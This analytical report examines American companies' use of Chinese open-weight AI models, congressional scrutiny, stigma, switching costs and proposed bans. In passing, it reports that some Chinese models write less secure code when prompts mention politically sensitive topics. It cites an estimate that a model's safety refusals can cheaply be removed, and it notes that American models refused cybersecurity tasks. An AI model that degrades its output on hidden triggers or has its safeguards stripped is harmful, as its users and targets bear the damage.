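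The same chairs concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. This finding is more credible because politicians hostile to Chinese AI have little reason to praise it. However, the chairs also wanted Washington to support American open-weight models, and the weakness of the existing ones helps that argument.

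The main safeguard was American hosting. Airbnb said it used Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers. This helps protect customers' data but can't fix a flaw in the model. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Such a flaw would matter more to Cursor, whose product writes software, than to a company that summarises phone calls.

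DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most other uses almost immediately. If so, the comparison with Huawei's equipment doesn't fit most of DoorDash's uses, and the company was still using most of these models by choice, since it could easily have stopped after the committees wrote to it in July. But DoorDash had a reason to tell Congress that it wasn't dependent on China.

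### Does stigma change what companies use or what they admit?

Public comments about Chinese models drew the committees' attention to DoorDash as well as Airbnb. According to Global Times, the chairs' letter to DoorDash cited an X post by co-founder Andy Fang. Other executives could reasonably conclude that they should avoid discussing these models publicly.

Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name without disclosing the Chinese base model, which the public learned about only after an independent developer identified it. Cursor's technical report now names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. This is the clearest documented case of undisclosed use, but stigma may not have been the reason for the silence, since software firms often don't name their suppliers. It would help to know whether companies that build on Meta's Llama name their base model more often than companies that build on Qwen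 or Kimi.

The House Homeland Security Committee listed as its first finding that Chinese models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Anyone who counts public statements is therefore measuring two things at once:

visible use = u × v

Suppose the share of American companies that use a Chinese model rises from 40 to 50 per cent in a year, while political pressure reduces the share of those users that say so publicly from 50 to 20 per cent. Visible use then falls from 20 to 10 per cent of companies. A journalist could conclude that American companies were abandoning Chinese AI, even though use had grown by a quarter.

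There is decent evidence that use of Chinese models kept growing under political pressure. They accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository of open models in the year before the House report, according to Bot Mutiny, although those downloads came from all over the world, not just from American companies. American companies' use of Chinese models through OpenRouter also grew quickly in the first half of 2026, as described earlier.

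Evidence that companies became quieter about foreign AI is weaker. Airbnb changed its emphasis and declined to comment to CNBC when the House report came out. Cursor and DoorDash did not respond. But companies under congressional investigation tend to avoid comment on any subject.

American companies discussed DeepSeek openly in 2025. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025, preliminary draft) used ChatGPT to analyse transcripts of listed companies' earnings calls with investors. After DeepSeek's release, companies that had previously talked more about generative AI were more likely than others to say they used or planned to use DeepSeek and other open models, and to include DeepSeek in code they published on GitHub. Repeating this analysis for the months before and after April 2026, when the House investigation began, would show whether companies have become more reluctant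 to name Chinese models.

Studying the companies that never speak publicly would require an anonymous survey, such as a list experiment. A random half of the companies see four ordinary statements about their use of AI and report only how many are true. The other half also see a fifth statement, “we use a Chinese model”. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent use a Chinese model, although no company has revealed its own answer. If only 12 per cent of similar companies say yes when researchers ask them directly, about three in five users are hiding it. Asking the same questions about French or American open-weight models would show how much of the secrecy has to do with China.

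Some companies still speak openly about Chinese models. In March 2026 Roland Busch, chief executive of the German engineering company Siemens, said there were “no disadvantages” to Chinese open models, according to Reuters' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*. As a German company, Siemens has less to fear from a US congressional committee than US companies do.

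In July a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI labs, signed an open letter about the drawbacks of restricting open models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), these drawbacks include losing cheap models and weakening competition among domestic suppliers. Signing with many others is safer than speaking alone, and a company can oppose restrictions without revealing that it uses Qwen.

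Openness can also hurt companies outside the United States. Constantin reports that the Indian company Sarvam, which had backing to build a sovereign Indian model, faced a backlash in November 2026 for reselling DeepSeek. People may have objected because DeepSeek is Chinese, or because they expected Sarvam to develop its own technology. If they objected mainly for the second reason, reselling an American model might have caused a similar reaction.

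### Companies that refuse or drop Chinese models

The committees wrote that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Constantin points out that the plan was exploratory, with no decision or timetable. Of the three companies the committees investigated, Anysphere is the closest example of one dropping Chinese AI under political pressure, but even its motive is unclear.

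"Geopolitical risk" could refer to several of the motives in the table. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, does a lot of work for the US government, so a rule against Chinese models in federal contracts could create a legal duty to avoid them. Business customers might object to a Chinese base model, which would damage the company's reputation. Moonshot or Beijing might block foreign access to newer versions of Kimi. The motive could also be commercial, since Elon Musk's companies make the Grok models and might prefer to build Cursor's next model on one of those. If Cursor announced that it had replaced Kimi, that would therefore be weak evidence of stigma unless the company explained why.

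Microsoft's policy towards DeepSeek, described earlier, is easier to interpret. Microsoft bans its employees from using the chatbot but offers the models on its own cloud, so it probably worries about where its data goes and has no general objection to Chinese AI.

Companies that have always refused Chinese models are harder to find, because a company that keeps using ChatGPT rarely makes the news. The known cases are therefore a biased sample. The House committees chose to investigate companies that had adopted Chinese models, so their report can't show how many others considered Qwen and rejected it because of politics. To find out, researchers would need records of companies' internal evaluations, including those of models that performed well but were rejected.

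American developers' safety rules can lead even customers who would prefer an American model to use a Chinese one. Hugging Face used a Chinese model for cybersecurity work in July 2026 after American models refused the tasks, according to Dunya News' *Chinese AI model gains attention after US safeguards limit cyber defence work* (2026).

### Chinese companies and foreign AI

The largest study of how companies talk about foreign AI comes from China. Chinese investors can question listed companies on public websites, and they often ask whether a company uses a particular AI model. In *AI sovereignty*, Jiang Wenxi and Gao Zhenyu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), with three colleagues at Fudan University, examined more than 28,000 of these exchanges from January 2022 to June 2025. CUHK Business School describes the paper in *When data security drives AI preference*.

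Adoption jumped after the launch of ChatGPT and again after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, when many companies that had been hesitant moved faster. The study did not find that cost was the reason companies avoided foreign models. Companies whose annual reports used more data-related terms were more reluctant to adopt foreign AI and more strongly preferred domestic AI.

This could equally be evidence for data security or legal duty. Three Chinese laws from 2017 and 2021 regulate how companies store data and send it abroad. A company with a lot of valuable data has more to lose from a leak and is also more likely to fall under these rules. All three laws predate the first exchanges in the study, so it couldn't compare companies' behaviour before and after them. It could compare companies with similar amounts of data in industries with stricter and looser rules. If the difference disappeared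 where the rules are loose, legal duty would be the better explanation.

DeepSeek's arrival also changed several things at once, so the faster adoption doesn't show which mattered most. OpenAI had withdrawn completely from China in 2024, closing off the partnerships and workarounds through which some companies had used its models. DeepSeek was Chinese and legally available, and its open weights let companies run it without sending data to anyone. Comparing it with Llama would help separate these factors, since Chinese companies could also run Llama on their own servers, but the comparison would have to allow for the difference in quality.

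Some Chinese companies distrust domestic providers too. In *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, sinocities quotes a manager at a leading Chinese cloud firm who said that trust in the market was low and data leaks were a huge problem. A company with these concerns might reject a closed model from Alibaba for the same reason it rejects ChatGPT. It would choose DeepSeek because it can download the model, and might be just as happy with a downloadable American model of the same quality.

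Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese companies still used foreign AI but limited it to low-risk work such as customer service and translation. Airbnb also used its Chinese models for customer support. Mistakes in customer support are usually easier to correct than mistakes in accounting or product design, though support conversations can contain a lot of personal data. Asking only whether a company uses foreign AI would miss these differences between tasks.

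The exchanges record what companies told investors in public, and Chinese companies have good reasons to advertise domestic AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for an “independent and controllable” AI ecosystem, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. A Chinese company may be eager to mention even a small task it runs on DeepSeek, but it has good reason not to mention that it still uses ChatGPT through a VPN. The study could therefore overstate the preference for domestic models, just as American companies' silence could hide their use of Chinese ones.

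Zhao used the same Chinese websites to ask companies whether they had deployed DeepSeek. Of the 925 that replied, 23.2 per cent had done so and another 31.6 per cent planned to. The other 45 per cent had no such plans, only months after the release of a free domestic model that had become a source of national pride. The true share without plans could be higher, since companies that had deployed DeepSeek or planned to had more reason to reply. The companies mentioned internal management slightly more often than products or services, so customers would be unaware of much of this use.

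### How investors reacted

Share prices give executives another reason to prefer domestic AI, or at least to talk about it. Jiang and colleagues found that Chinese companies' shares rose significantly when the companies announced they were adopting AI, especially in strategic national industries. When such companies said they were using foreign AI, their shares did worse or at best stayed unchanged. The business school's account doesn't give the size of either reaction.

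Patriotic investors could cause this pattern, but so could investors who care only about profit. If they expect Beijing to penalise a state-linked company for sending data to an American service, they should pay less for its shares whatever they think of the United States. Timing may also matter, because many announcements about DeepSeek probably came in early 2025, when investors were excited about Chinese technology in general. A fair test would compare domestic and foreign announcements by similar companies in the same weeks.

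Zhao studied how American investors reacted to DeepSeek. The method starts by predicting each company's return on each day from general movements in the stock market, then adds up the differences between the actual and predicted returns:

CAR = Σ(actual return − predicted return)

Zhao measured each share's cumulative abnormal return (CAR), the difference between its actual and expected returns, added up over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025. If a share was expected to rise by 1 per cent over that period and rose by 2.2 per cent, its CAR was about 1.2 per cent. Companies that had talked more about generative AI in 2023 and 2024 gained 1.2 per cent relative to those that had talked about it less. That gain was worth about $200 billion across the 733 companies that had talked about it more. Shares in AI developers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao left out of this comparison,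 lost 4.6 per cent.

The gains were larger for companies with tight finances and for those with more reason to protect confidential information, such as those that spend heavily on research. This fits the idea that investors valued a cheap model that companies could run privately. Investors evidently did not expect hostility to China to cancel the benefit.

Investors may not have expected American companies to use DeepSeek itself, however. A good free model from China puts pressure on OpenAI to cut its prices, and other developers can copy its methods, so even a company that would never use Chinese software benefits. The Chinese and American results also come from different kinds of events, since Jiang and colleagues studied companies' own announcements and Zhao studied the release of a model. The results therefore can't show that American investors care less about nationality than Chinese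 investors do. Testing that would require measuring how American companies' shares moved when the public learned that they used Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash are both listed, but two companies are far too few for a reliable estimate.

### Being cut off by a domestic supplier

A company can lose access to a model without any dispute between states. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before.

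The notice was 76 days, which OpenAI called the maximum the contract provided. That is less than half of the six months DoorDash might need to replace an embedded model. Moonshot could not have cut off access to Kimi K2.5 in the same way, because Anysphere already had the weights. For a company that mainly fears being cut off, a downloaded Chinese model can be safer than a rented American one.

The protection covers only the version the company has downloaded. The House committees noted that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep its old model and still fall behind competitors with access to newer ones. How much this matters depends on the job. A model that summarises support calls well today will presumably still do it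 well in two years, but programmers may want the newest model every few months.

IANS reports that a July 2026 tender for a Chinese People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. The isolated network guards against leaks, and using several models guards against losing any one supplier. An army could also run an American model such as Llama on an isolated network, so the choice of Chinese developers suggests that data security wasn't the only consideration.

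### European moves away from American providers

In Europe, announcements are easier to find than completed changes of supplier. The European Union presented its Technological Sovereignty Package in June 2026 to protect the bloc's "digital independence", according to the South China Morning Post. That same month, Canada included sovereign AI in a C$2.3 billion national strategy, and Japan, South Korea and India were also working towards greater autonomy. Such strategies may eventually pay for alternatives, but they don't in themselves move civil servants from ChatGPT to Mistral.

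Fortune reported, as cited earlier, that Germany, France and the Netherlands had taken Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure. Each country has many public bodies, so this could be true of some ministries while others still depend on Microsoft. Replacing Microsoft's general software is also different from replacing a frontier AI model. An office could move its email to a European company while its staff kept using ChatGPT in a browser.

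It is unclear which motive matters most in these moves. Fear of being cut off became a more plausible motive after American export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's models in 2026. Legal duty matters too, because European law sets strict rules for protecting personal data, wherever the company processing it is based. These rules can make using an American supplier more trouble than it is worth, even though they don't ban it. A public body may also want to show voters that it is spending their money in Europe. Officials can describe all of these motives as "sovereignty", so they have little reason to separate them.

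Governments that want AI sovereignty often don't plan to stop using foreign AI. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, which need not involve self-sufficiency. The motives it lists include national security, economic competitiveness and ensuring models work in local languages. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with efforts to build their own. On this view, a government could sign a long contract with OpenAI as part of its sovereignty policy if the contract made a sudden loss of access less likely.

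Customers who leave an American provider can also choose a Chinese model instead of a European one. The Siemens executive's praise for Chinese open models shows that some European companies see them as an option, and a European supplier could quietly build its product on Qwen, as Anysphere did with Kimi. A ministry that bought the product would have a European contract, data stored in Europe and a Chinese model. This would satisfy an official who feared that the US government would suddenly cut off access, but not one who distrusted the Chinese government.

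Procurement records could show which organisations have actually switched AI suppliers. They would need to include the date the old contract ended, the number of staff who had switched and the name of the model the new product uses. A ministry that launches a European chatbot but renews its American licences has added a supplier without replacing the old one.

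## Adoption forecasts and dependence on foreign models

A ban and political stigma can both shrink a Chinese model's market share, but a forecast should treat them separately. A ban takes the model away from certain users on a set date, while stigma leaves it available but makes some people less likely to choose it. A lower price can win back some of the people put off by stigma, but not those who obey a ban.

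### A market with a ban and stigma

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model would have 60 per cent of a market if politics played no part, and the government then bans it for 20 per cent of users. If those users would have chosen the model at the same rate as everyone else, it keeps 60 per cent of the remaining 80 per cent, so its market share falls to 48 per cent.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of the users who can still choose are averse to Chinese AI, and pick the model 48 per cent of the time instead of 60. That is the effect of a stigma of 0.5 in the simple model of choice described earlier, and it is a coincidence that the number 48 appears twice. The Chinese model's share is then:

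share = (1 − b) × [(1 − h) × p + h × q]

Here b is the fraction of users under the ban and h is the fraction of the others who are averse. Users who are not averse choose the model with probability p, and averse users with probability q. The model's share is 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.48), or about 45 per cent. The ban reduces the share by 12 percentage points and stigma by another 3.

The next table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

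| Assumption | Starting value | Share if halved | Share if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users under the ban | 20% | 51% | 34% |
| Advantage in quality and price (d) | 0.405 | 41% | 53% |
| Averse users among the rest | 30% | 47% | 42% |
| Strength of their stigma (s) | 0.5 | 47% | 42% |

The share of users the ban covers matters most, followed by the model's quality and price. But this ranking depends on the starting value of 20 per cent for that share, and a rule that covers only government devices reaches far fewer people. If a ban covers 2 per cent of users, the model loses 1.2 points to the ban and 3.5 to stigma. With these numbers, a ban has to cover about 6 per cent of users to have as large an effect as stigma.

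The calculation also assumes that the people under the ban are no more averse than anyone else, but officials and defence contractors may well be. Suppose that 30 out of 100 users are averse and the ban covers 20 of those 30. Only 10 of the remaining 80 are averse, so the model's share is 47 per cent instead of 45. Leaks in the ban would also raise the share. If a quarter of the banned users carry on as before, as some Italians did with DeepSeek's website, it is about 48 per cent.

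An average forecast can mislead when a ban is uncertain. With a 25 per cent chance of the ban, the expected share is about 53 per cent, but the actual share would be about 45 per cent with the ban and 56 per cent without it. A company planning its spending therefore needs both of these possible shares and the probability of the ban.

Forecasters can also count stigma twice. The example starts from an imaginary market without politics, but most real forecasts start from current use, which already reflects today's bans and stigma. Forecasters who start from current use should lower their estimates only if they expect bans or stigma to increase.

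### What published forecasts leave out

Numerical forecasts of Chinese and American market shares are hard to find. The closest is Aubakirova and colleagues' view, described earlier, that open-weight models had settled at about 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens. Within a year, that figure was at least 35 points too low, a much larger error than the 3-point effect of stigma in the example. A forecaster who estimated the effect of stigma exactly could still be far off by misjudging how fast the models improve or how many tokens coding agents use.

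The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the congressional advisory body that published Luong's paper, said China uses cheap open models in factories, logistics networks and robots, which generate data that developers use to improve the models. This gives China a “self-reinforcing competitive advantage”, according to The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

This account leaves out foreigners' political feelings. That's reasonable for what happens inside China, since an American boycott wouldn't stop a factory in Shenzhen from collecting data. But a better model gains users abroad only if people there are willing and allowed to use it. Foreign use may also add little to the loop, because a model running on an American company's own servers doesn't automatically send data back to its developer.

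According to IANS, the House chairs who investigated Airbnb warned that in five years much of the world, including much of the United States, could be running on AI shaped by the Chinese Communist Party. They seem to assume that businesses will keep choosing models by price and performance, whatever politicians say about China. But they also want sellers to disclose which models their products use, which would slow adoption only if some buyers then refused products that use Chinese ones.

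In *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the geopolitical strategist Jake Sotiriadis calls trust “the decisive variable” and expects many of America’s partners to choose technology they can trust if Washington offers them dependable access. He also writes that cost-sensitive governments and businesses are quickly adopting Chinese models, which suggests that trust is not the deciding factor for them.

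Each of these scenarios would be difficult to prove wrong. A testable forecast would name a measure, a date and a legal situation. For example, it could give one range for the share of American companies' API spending that goes to Chinese models in 2028 if Congress doesn't restrict commercial use, and another if it does.

### How hard a model is to replace

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption of Chinese AI creates "structural dependencies" that give the Communist Party leverage. But people can use a product heavily without depending on it. Someone who uses DeepSeek every day but could just as easily use ChatGPT hardly depends on DeepSeek. A company depends on a model to the extent that replacing it would take a long time or cost a lot.

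The cost of switching includes the engineers' time and any increase in running costs afterwards. At the prices given earlier for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 ($1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens), a company that processes 100 billion tokens a year would pay about $360,000 more each year for the American model. For a heavy user, the higher running costs could soon exceed the cost of the engineers' time.

The time matters mainly in comparison with how long the old model keeps working:

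gap = time to replace the model − time the old model keeps working

If a company needed six months to replace a model, like DoorDash, but got only 76 days' notice, like Cursor, it would spend more than three months without a working model. If the old model keeps working indefinitely, there is no gap, however long the replacement takes.

Dependence therefore varies with how a company uses the model:

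| | API | Downloaded weights | Product built on a modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed to replace it | Change some code and prompts, then test | The same, and set up the new model on the company's servers | Train a different base model, then test the whole product |
| If the developer ends access | The service stops when the notice runs out | The copy keeps working | The product keeps working |
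| What the company then misses | The model itself | Newer versions | Newer base models for future products |

The API column describes a service that the developer runs. If several cloud providers offer the same open-weight model, a customer who loses access to one provider can move to another and keep using the model.

A modified model takes the most work to replace because the modifications change that model's own parameters, and a developer can't simply transfer those changes to a model with a different design. To replace Kimi, Anysphere could reuse its training data and methods, but it would have to pay for the training again. Its customers can switch to another coding tool more easily, and they don't need to know which model Cursor runs on to do so.

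A model's weights are a large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off remotely. A government can forbid companies to use their copies, and most companies would probably obey. But a ban wouldn't delete those copies, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out, and it would be hard to enforce against people the government can't identify.

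Developers can withhold updates to open-weight models because each new version is a separate file that they can keep private. In July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on new open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Uren also cites a Z.ai executive who said in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. A developer with millions of users abroad might no longer feel that it has to release its models openly.

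Licences can also create dependence. According to Just Security, companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can use Kimi K3 commercially. If Amazon offered K3 on its cloud, its customers could depend on Amazon's contract with Moonshot without having seen the terms.

Downloading a model also does not protect a company from the model's faults. The security firm CrowdStrike measured the coding flaw mentioned earlier and found that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities. Nobody in Beijing can take a downloaded copy away from an American company, but the company may want to replace it quickly, and will have to live with the flaw until it does.

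### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

In their April letter to Anysphere, the House chairs said they feared that software across the American economy, government and defence industry would come to depend on Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*. They drew a comparison with Huawei and ZTE. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks. The carriers that kept buying it were mostly small and rural, and Congress eventually paid $5 billion to "rip and replace" it.

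The comparison is right about how the products spread. Buyers chose Huawei's equipment for the same reasons that Airbnb chose Qwen, and an official warning did not stop them. The comparison is less convincing about removal, because a carrier has to buy new hardware and install it at each site, whereas a company that changes its AI model can usually keep the same servers and run both models side by side until the new one works.

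In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report, the chairs argue that AI is harder to remove because tracing adapted and renamed copies of a model is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. They have a point. It took an independent developer to discover that Cursor's model came from Moonshot, and few people would investigate a product that hardly anyone uses.

According to the foreword, replacing these copies can take “months of work”, while Smalley reports a warning that removing Chinese models could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Both estimates could be true if each replacement takes months and finding all the copies takes years.

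Replacing embedded Chinese AI models would cost as much as the $5 billion Huawei programme if about 6,700 of them had to be replaced. This rough estimate assumes that each replacement takes five engineers six months, at $300,000 a year per engineer, for a total of $750,000. If DoorDash is typical and companies can drop most of their Chinese models almost immediately, reaching 6,700 such replacements would require very wide adoption. The estimate leaves out the higher price of the new models.

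It also isn't clear why taxpayers should pay to replace companies' AI models. Small rural carriers may have been unable to afford new networks, but Airbnb and DoorDash can afford to replace a customer-support model. A start-up whose whole product runs on Qwen might struggle.

The chairs' other example, the Chinese drone maker DJI, may be a better guide. In December 2025 the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components. A similar rule for AI would cover new versions of Kimi or Qwen but not existing copies. AI models become outdated quickly, and companies could replace their old ones as that happened, so a much smaller clean-up might be enough.

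### What the House chairs recommend

The House report makes 12 recommendations under five headings, which cover building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying of American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. According to Bot Mutiny and Smalley, they include:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models
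- a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an “AI bill of materials” that lists the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers
- a ban on Chinese models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models.

None of these measures would stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer support. In the forecast above, the two bans would increase b, probably slightly. The bill of materials could increase stigma by showing customers which models they are using. It would also make the models easier to remove later, since much of the difficulty is in finding them.

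The American open-weight initiative could have the largest effect on market share. If it produced models that matched the Chinese model on quality and price, the Chinese share in the example would fall from 45 to 37 per cent, even if attitudes towards China did not change. Such models would also help companies that want to run models on their own servers, which a ban alone would not do.

Reducing adoption by American companies wouldn't address every danger in the report, because a hacker can download an open model whether or not companies like DoorDash use it. Bot Mutiny cites an assessment that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400.

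### Dependence on a few American suppliers

A broad ban would also reduce the number of suppliers. Suppose Chinese models have 45 per cent of a market, two large American developers have 40 per cent between them and smaller developers have 15 per cent. If a ban removes the Chinese models and their users move to the other suppliers in proportion to existing market shares, the two large developers would have 40/55 of the market, or 73 per cent. Fewer suppliers would probably mean higher prices, and a company that had a dispute with one supplier would have fewer alternatives.

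Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to “eliminate their open-source competition”. An anonymous source close to the administration said leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months.

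The public record is more mixed. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversations with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). OpenAI also joined the 179 AI companies that had already signed the industry's July letter in defence of open models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic did not sign the letter. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but supports measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models (training a model on another model's output).

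The letter never mentioned China. It asked for continued access to “open models already available worldwide”, which includes Kimi and Qwen.

Depending on American suppliers is safer for Americans than depending on Chinese ones, because an American customer can sue OpenAI in an American court, and Congress can regulate OpenAI much more easily than Moonshot. Someone who worries mainly about a conflict with China could reasonably accept a more concentrated market in return for that safety. But running a Chinese model on American servers would also provide most of it, at least against a loss of access.

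A ban might also create demand for new American competitors. The American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026, and Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. If Beam and similar models become good enough, customers who lose Qwen can switch to them. A ban before then would push more of those customers towards closed models.

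### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

By mid-November 2026, US officials had neither restricted nor punished Chinese AI companies over the spread of their models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. They had considered it several times. In 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their open models. Other officials considered a security advisory, and an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios reported that officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these plans.

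Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. After officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be “on the table”. Moonshot denied the accusation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Fable had come out too late to have influenced K3 much. Uren wrote that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the list, but according to Zhou it had not done so by mid-October.

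An Entity List designation might not affect adoption much. The list restricts exports to a company, and Americans who download its models are importing them, although Axios reported that a designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Cloud providers might drop a listed company's models out of caution, but Z.ai remained popular on OpenRouter long after it was listed, which suggests that many developers would keep using such models.

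The Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains are better suited to the purpose. According to Just Security, the department could use them to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. It has used these powers against a single company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, in 2024, and against a product category, Chinese connected vehicles, in 2025. Either kind of rule could cover enough users to affect a forecast, although private copies of the models would remain.

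The White House chose a lighter approach in the summer. Its AI framework, which it did not plan to publish, relies on developers voluntarily submitting closed models for review and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Policy on Chinese models was still unresolved.

Congress has concentrated on the government's own use of Chinese models. On 1 October 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would ban federal agencies from using these models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The ban would also affect existing systems. In September, Reuters found a US government website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. If Congress doesn't pass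 the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, but the ban was not yet law (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

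The Senate text also covers models substantially derived from the banned ones, including by distillation, so an American model trained largely on Qwen's answers could be banned too. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and ordinary businesses might drop Chinese models entirely rather than maintain two versions of its product. The ban could therefore affect many more users than the Defense Department has, and a forecaster who counted only military staff would set b too low.

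Two proposals in Just Security would test models before restricting them. One would let any model, Chinese or American, onto the US market if it passed tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The other would develop security standards, then use test results to decide which models to restrict. The first proposal assumes that Chinese models could pass. The former State Department official who wrote the second thinks that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting its standards, which would also cover ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. If so, an apparently neutral rule could ban Chinese models in practice, depending on which tests it used.

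In November the administration was considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters described this as a “name and shame” campaign that would avoid new restrictions, but could not determine whether the idea was gaining support. House committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed it.

Such a rule would also give forecasters much better data on how many companies use Chinese models and whether they stop once their customers can find out. Companies might drop the models just before the rule took effect, so researchers would need an anonymous survey beforehand to measure the full change.

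## What export controls and access bans do to foreign demand

A ban on Chinese models would limit what Americans can use. The United States already limits what foreigners can buy from it, including chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and on 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need a licence to sell them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that chips will be diverted, though qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates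 that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Customers that American AI companies turn away

American AI companies have their own rules about whom they serve. China has long blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers could still build products on OpenAI's models through its API. In June 2024, OpenAI told them it would block API traffic from unsupported countries and regions starting 9 July. Its list of 188 supported countries and regions left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* and Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that no government had ordered the move.

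Nearly ten Chinese developers, including Baidu and Moonshot, quickly offered discounts to customers losing access to OpenAI. *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* (Zhang, 2024), in the state-run China Daily, said OpenAI's exit might push Chinese companies to innovate more. A company that moved to Baidu that July had lost its supplier and received a discount, so its move isn't evidence of how it felt about the United States. Some companies did not have to move. Chinese developers with servers overseas noticed no immediate change, according to Caixin Global (2024).

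Anthropic closed a similar gap in September 2025. Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, so Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies geopolitical framing to customers rather than developers. It calls China an adversarial nation and argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and help intelligence services, whatever their employees want.

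Anthropic's geopolitical framing did not end Chinese demand for Claude. According to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026), Anthropic was tightening its controls again in July 2026 after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to get round them. ByteDance had a domestic alternative, since it makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. However, reports about companies that still use Claude would not include any that gave it up in anger.

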